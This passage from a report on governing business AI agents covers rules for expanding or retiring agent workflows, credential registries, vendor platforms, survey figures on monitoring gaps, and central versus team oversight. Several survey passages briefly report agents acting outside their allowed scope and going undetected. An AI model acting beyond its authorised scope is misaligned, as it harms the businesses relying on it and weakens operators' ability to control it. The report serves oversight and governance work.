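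Trace findings show how well an agent performs, credential records show how much harm it could do, and past incidents show whether the operator can repair it. A rule for deciding about a workflow can use all three:

| Evidence | Expand | Hold | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace findings | Few failures on the current model and on the kind of task proposed | Too few relevant runs, or failures are rising | Correcting the agent takes longer than doing the job by hand |
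| Credential records | Own credentials, no wider than the job needs, with a tested way to revoke them | Shared key, unclear scope or missing owner | No use for months, or nobody will take ownership |
| Past incidents | Causes repaired and saved tests pass | Cause unknown or repair untested | The same failure returns after several repairs |

The retailer should expand a workflow only if all three rows allow it, because good results in one row do not make up for bad ones in another. An agent whose payments key is shared by three programs is difficult to stop, even if its traces are excellent. Either of the first two problems in the last column may be reason enough to retire a workflow. If evidence is missing, the retailer should leave the workflow as it is.

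After the lamp incident, the refund agent would stay on hold until the retailer had finished the repairs and the agent had passed the saved lamp tests, even if its traces looked good again before then. The retailer could then try the higher limit.

The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 executives at large US public companies. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 92% of the organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews affected what they deployed. But 47% of the companies piloting or deploying agents admitted they had at some point bypassed their governance process to meet a deadline.

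Companies tend to pay less attention to retiring agents than to launching them. SecurityBrief UK reports that 31% of agent pilots had been left paused indefinitely, citing what appears to be research by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, a vendor. A paused pilot may keep its credentials, so the retailer could revoke them automatically after 30 days unless the owner objects. It should keep the registry entry and mark it as retired, so that if an old key turns up in a log, someone can find out whose it was.

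### What management platforms record and enforce

Operators can buy much of this infrastructure. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists problems developers otherwise have to solve themselves, such as where an agent runs, how it resumes after an interruption, and whether anyone can inspect what it did in earlier sessions. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Claude Managed Agents has Anthropic run the model and its surrounding software and create a sandbox when the agent needs to execute code. Anthropic also supplies credentials, session records, monitoring and hosting as services. The customer remains responsible for the task, the context and the business knowledge.

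Retool makes a similar offer, in which each new agent inherits the platform's permissions, approval steps and audit log. In its example, four agents handle a failing website at night. The agent that investigates can read measurements but cannot post messages, and another agent posts updates but cannot read the measurements. The agents can recommend undoing the latest software change, but a person has to trigger it. The log records every tool call with its inputs, outputs and time.

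These are vendors' descriptions of their own products. They cover what an agent can access and what it did, but not whether it should have done it. A platform can enforce a $100 limit and record eleven refunds, but the retailer still has to set the maximum at two refunds per ticket.

Before relying on such a platform, whether from these companies or from competitors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, an operator should check whether the trace identifies the credential at each step, whether it can pause one agent without stopping the others, and whether it can export its traces and registry. Export matters because the platform may fail or be breached. When Salesloft took Drift offline in 2025, Drift customers also lost the page that listed their connections.

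### How many operators have these arrangements

The available surveys all come from organisations with a stake in the subject, and they rarely cover registries, owners or traces directly. The best figures on registries are about agents missing from them. The Paypers reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had found agents they did not know about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% felt confident that they could monitor agents. The unknown agents were mostly in internal scripts, AI platforms, purchased software and tools that developers had built.

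In EY's survey, 26% of the companies could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems, although 98% had a formal AI policy. This is compatible with the higher figure, since a company can report finding unknown agents only if it can detect them. Dataconomy reports that 92% of 235 security chiefs and senior security leaders lacked full visibility into their AI identities. That survey came from Saviynt, which sells identity software, and the publisher Cybersecurity Insiders. "Full visibility" is a demanding standard, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of how large the gaps are.

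The evidence on ownership is only indirect. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 37% thought AI had made it unclear who owned a decision, and that 25% of companies that had introduced AI quickly had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. The consulting firm Avanade appears to have sponsored the survey, since Pogorelec quotes its chief executive on the results.

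Monitoring coverage looks poor. In a later survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near-miss in the past year that needed intervention. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents, while 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions. EY, which sells advice on such controls, also found that organisations with them were more likely to report larger savings, but that may be because well-run companies have both.

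Few organisations are prepared to contain agents quickly or to retire them. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 65% of companies in the research for Cequence had seen an agent act outside its scope. According to SecurityBrief UK, 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders, and 21% said they had a mature way of governing agents.

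Respondents described their own organisations, often without a common definition of an agent, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the surveys consistently show that written policies are far more common than the ability to find and stop every agent.

### Central control or control by each team

The best argument for central control is that some failures are visible only from the centre. No single team can see that twelve workflows share a key, that a model update has affected several of them, or that a wrong stock figure began in another department. When a supplier is breached, one central team can replace all the affected tokens that day, whereas sixty teams would each have to notice the news. Central control also saves work. Retool argues that security staff can approve a platform once instead of approving every agent.

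Those who favour control by each team point out that a central reviewer doesn't know the work. Customer support can tell a broken lamp from one the customer disliked, but a security engineer reading the same trace may not be able to. Central approval is also slow. AWS found companies still using reviews designed for six-month projects on work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for permission, some teams stop asking, and the policy ends up "pushing it underground". The retailer would then have more unregistered agents than it would with no policy.

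Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder*, a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, reports that fifteen members of a steering committee, none of them software developers, had working agents within a week. The company thought that sending every agent through its developers would have limited how fast it could grow. But some control remained central. The employees filled in a configuration and a prompt, submitted them as proposed changes to a shared repository, and ran the agents on a platform they had not built.

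That division of labour seems right for most operators. A central team can run the registry, credentials, trace storage and the controls for pausing agents, while each team defines what good work looks like, reads its own traces and writes its own tests. Central reviews should be few enough to be done quickly. If the central team reviewed all sixty workflows every quarter, it would do 240 reviews a year, or about one every working day. Reviewing only the high tier that often would mean 20 a year.

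The teams still need some shared rules. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies allowed employees to build or deploy agents themselves, but only 60% of those had formal policies for the whole organisation. The two sides must also agree on who may raise an agent's autonomy. The owner benefits from a faster workflow, but the agent's mistakes may harm another department. For high-risk agents, the owner should therefore propose the change and someone outside the team should approve it.

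### Existing security practice or new functions

Craig Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, argues that companies only have to reframe what they already know. The incidents of the past two years support this. Limited permissions, separate test systems and regular replacement of secrets are all old advice, and following it would have prevented or reduced much of the damage at PocketOS, at Replit and in the Drift theft. A separate department for agents might also lack the security team's authority and experience, and each might assume the other was handling a problem. Rocky Giglio, who runs the consultancy Cloud Security Pros, told Alspach that the answer is "almost too simple, which is good security practice".

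Giglio added that companies will have to build controls for some new things, and the strongest case for new functions starts with that need. During the lamp run, a security team could have followed its procedures perfectly without noticing anything wrong. Somebody has to judge whether the agents' decisions are good, retest the agents when the model changes, and repair what they have stored in memory, which is work that conventional programs rarely create.

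Credential tracking fits well into existing security work if the team can keep up with the number of agents. Incident response needs additions, such as pausing a tool and saving an agent's memory, but the security team can still lead it. Trace review is mostly a new job, closer to quality control than to security. It may not need a new department, because the teams that own the sixty workflows can share it. The 34 hours of daily reading come to about half an hour per workflow, and those teams already know what a correct refund or invoice looks like.
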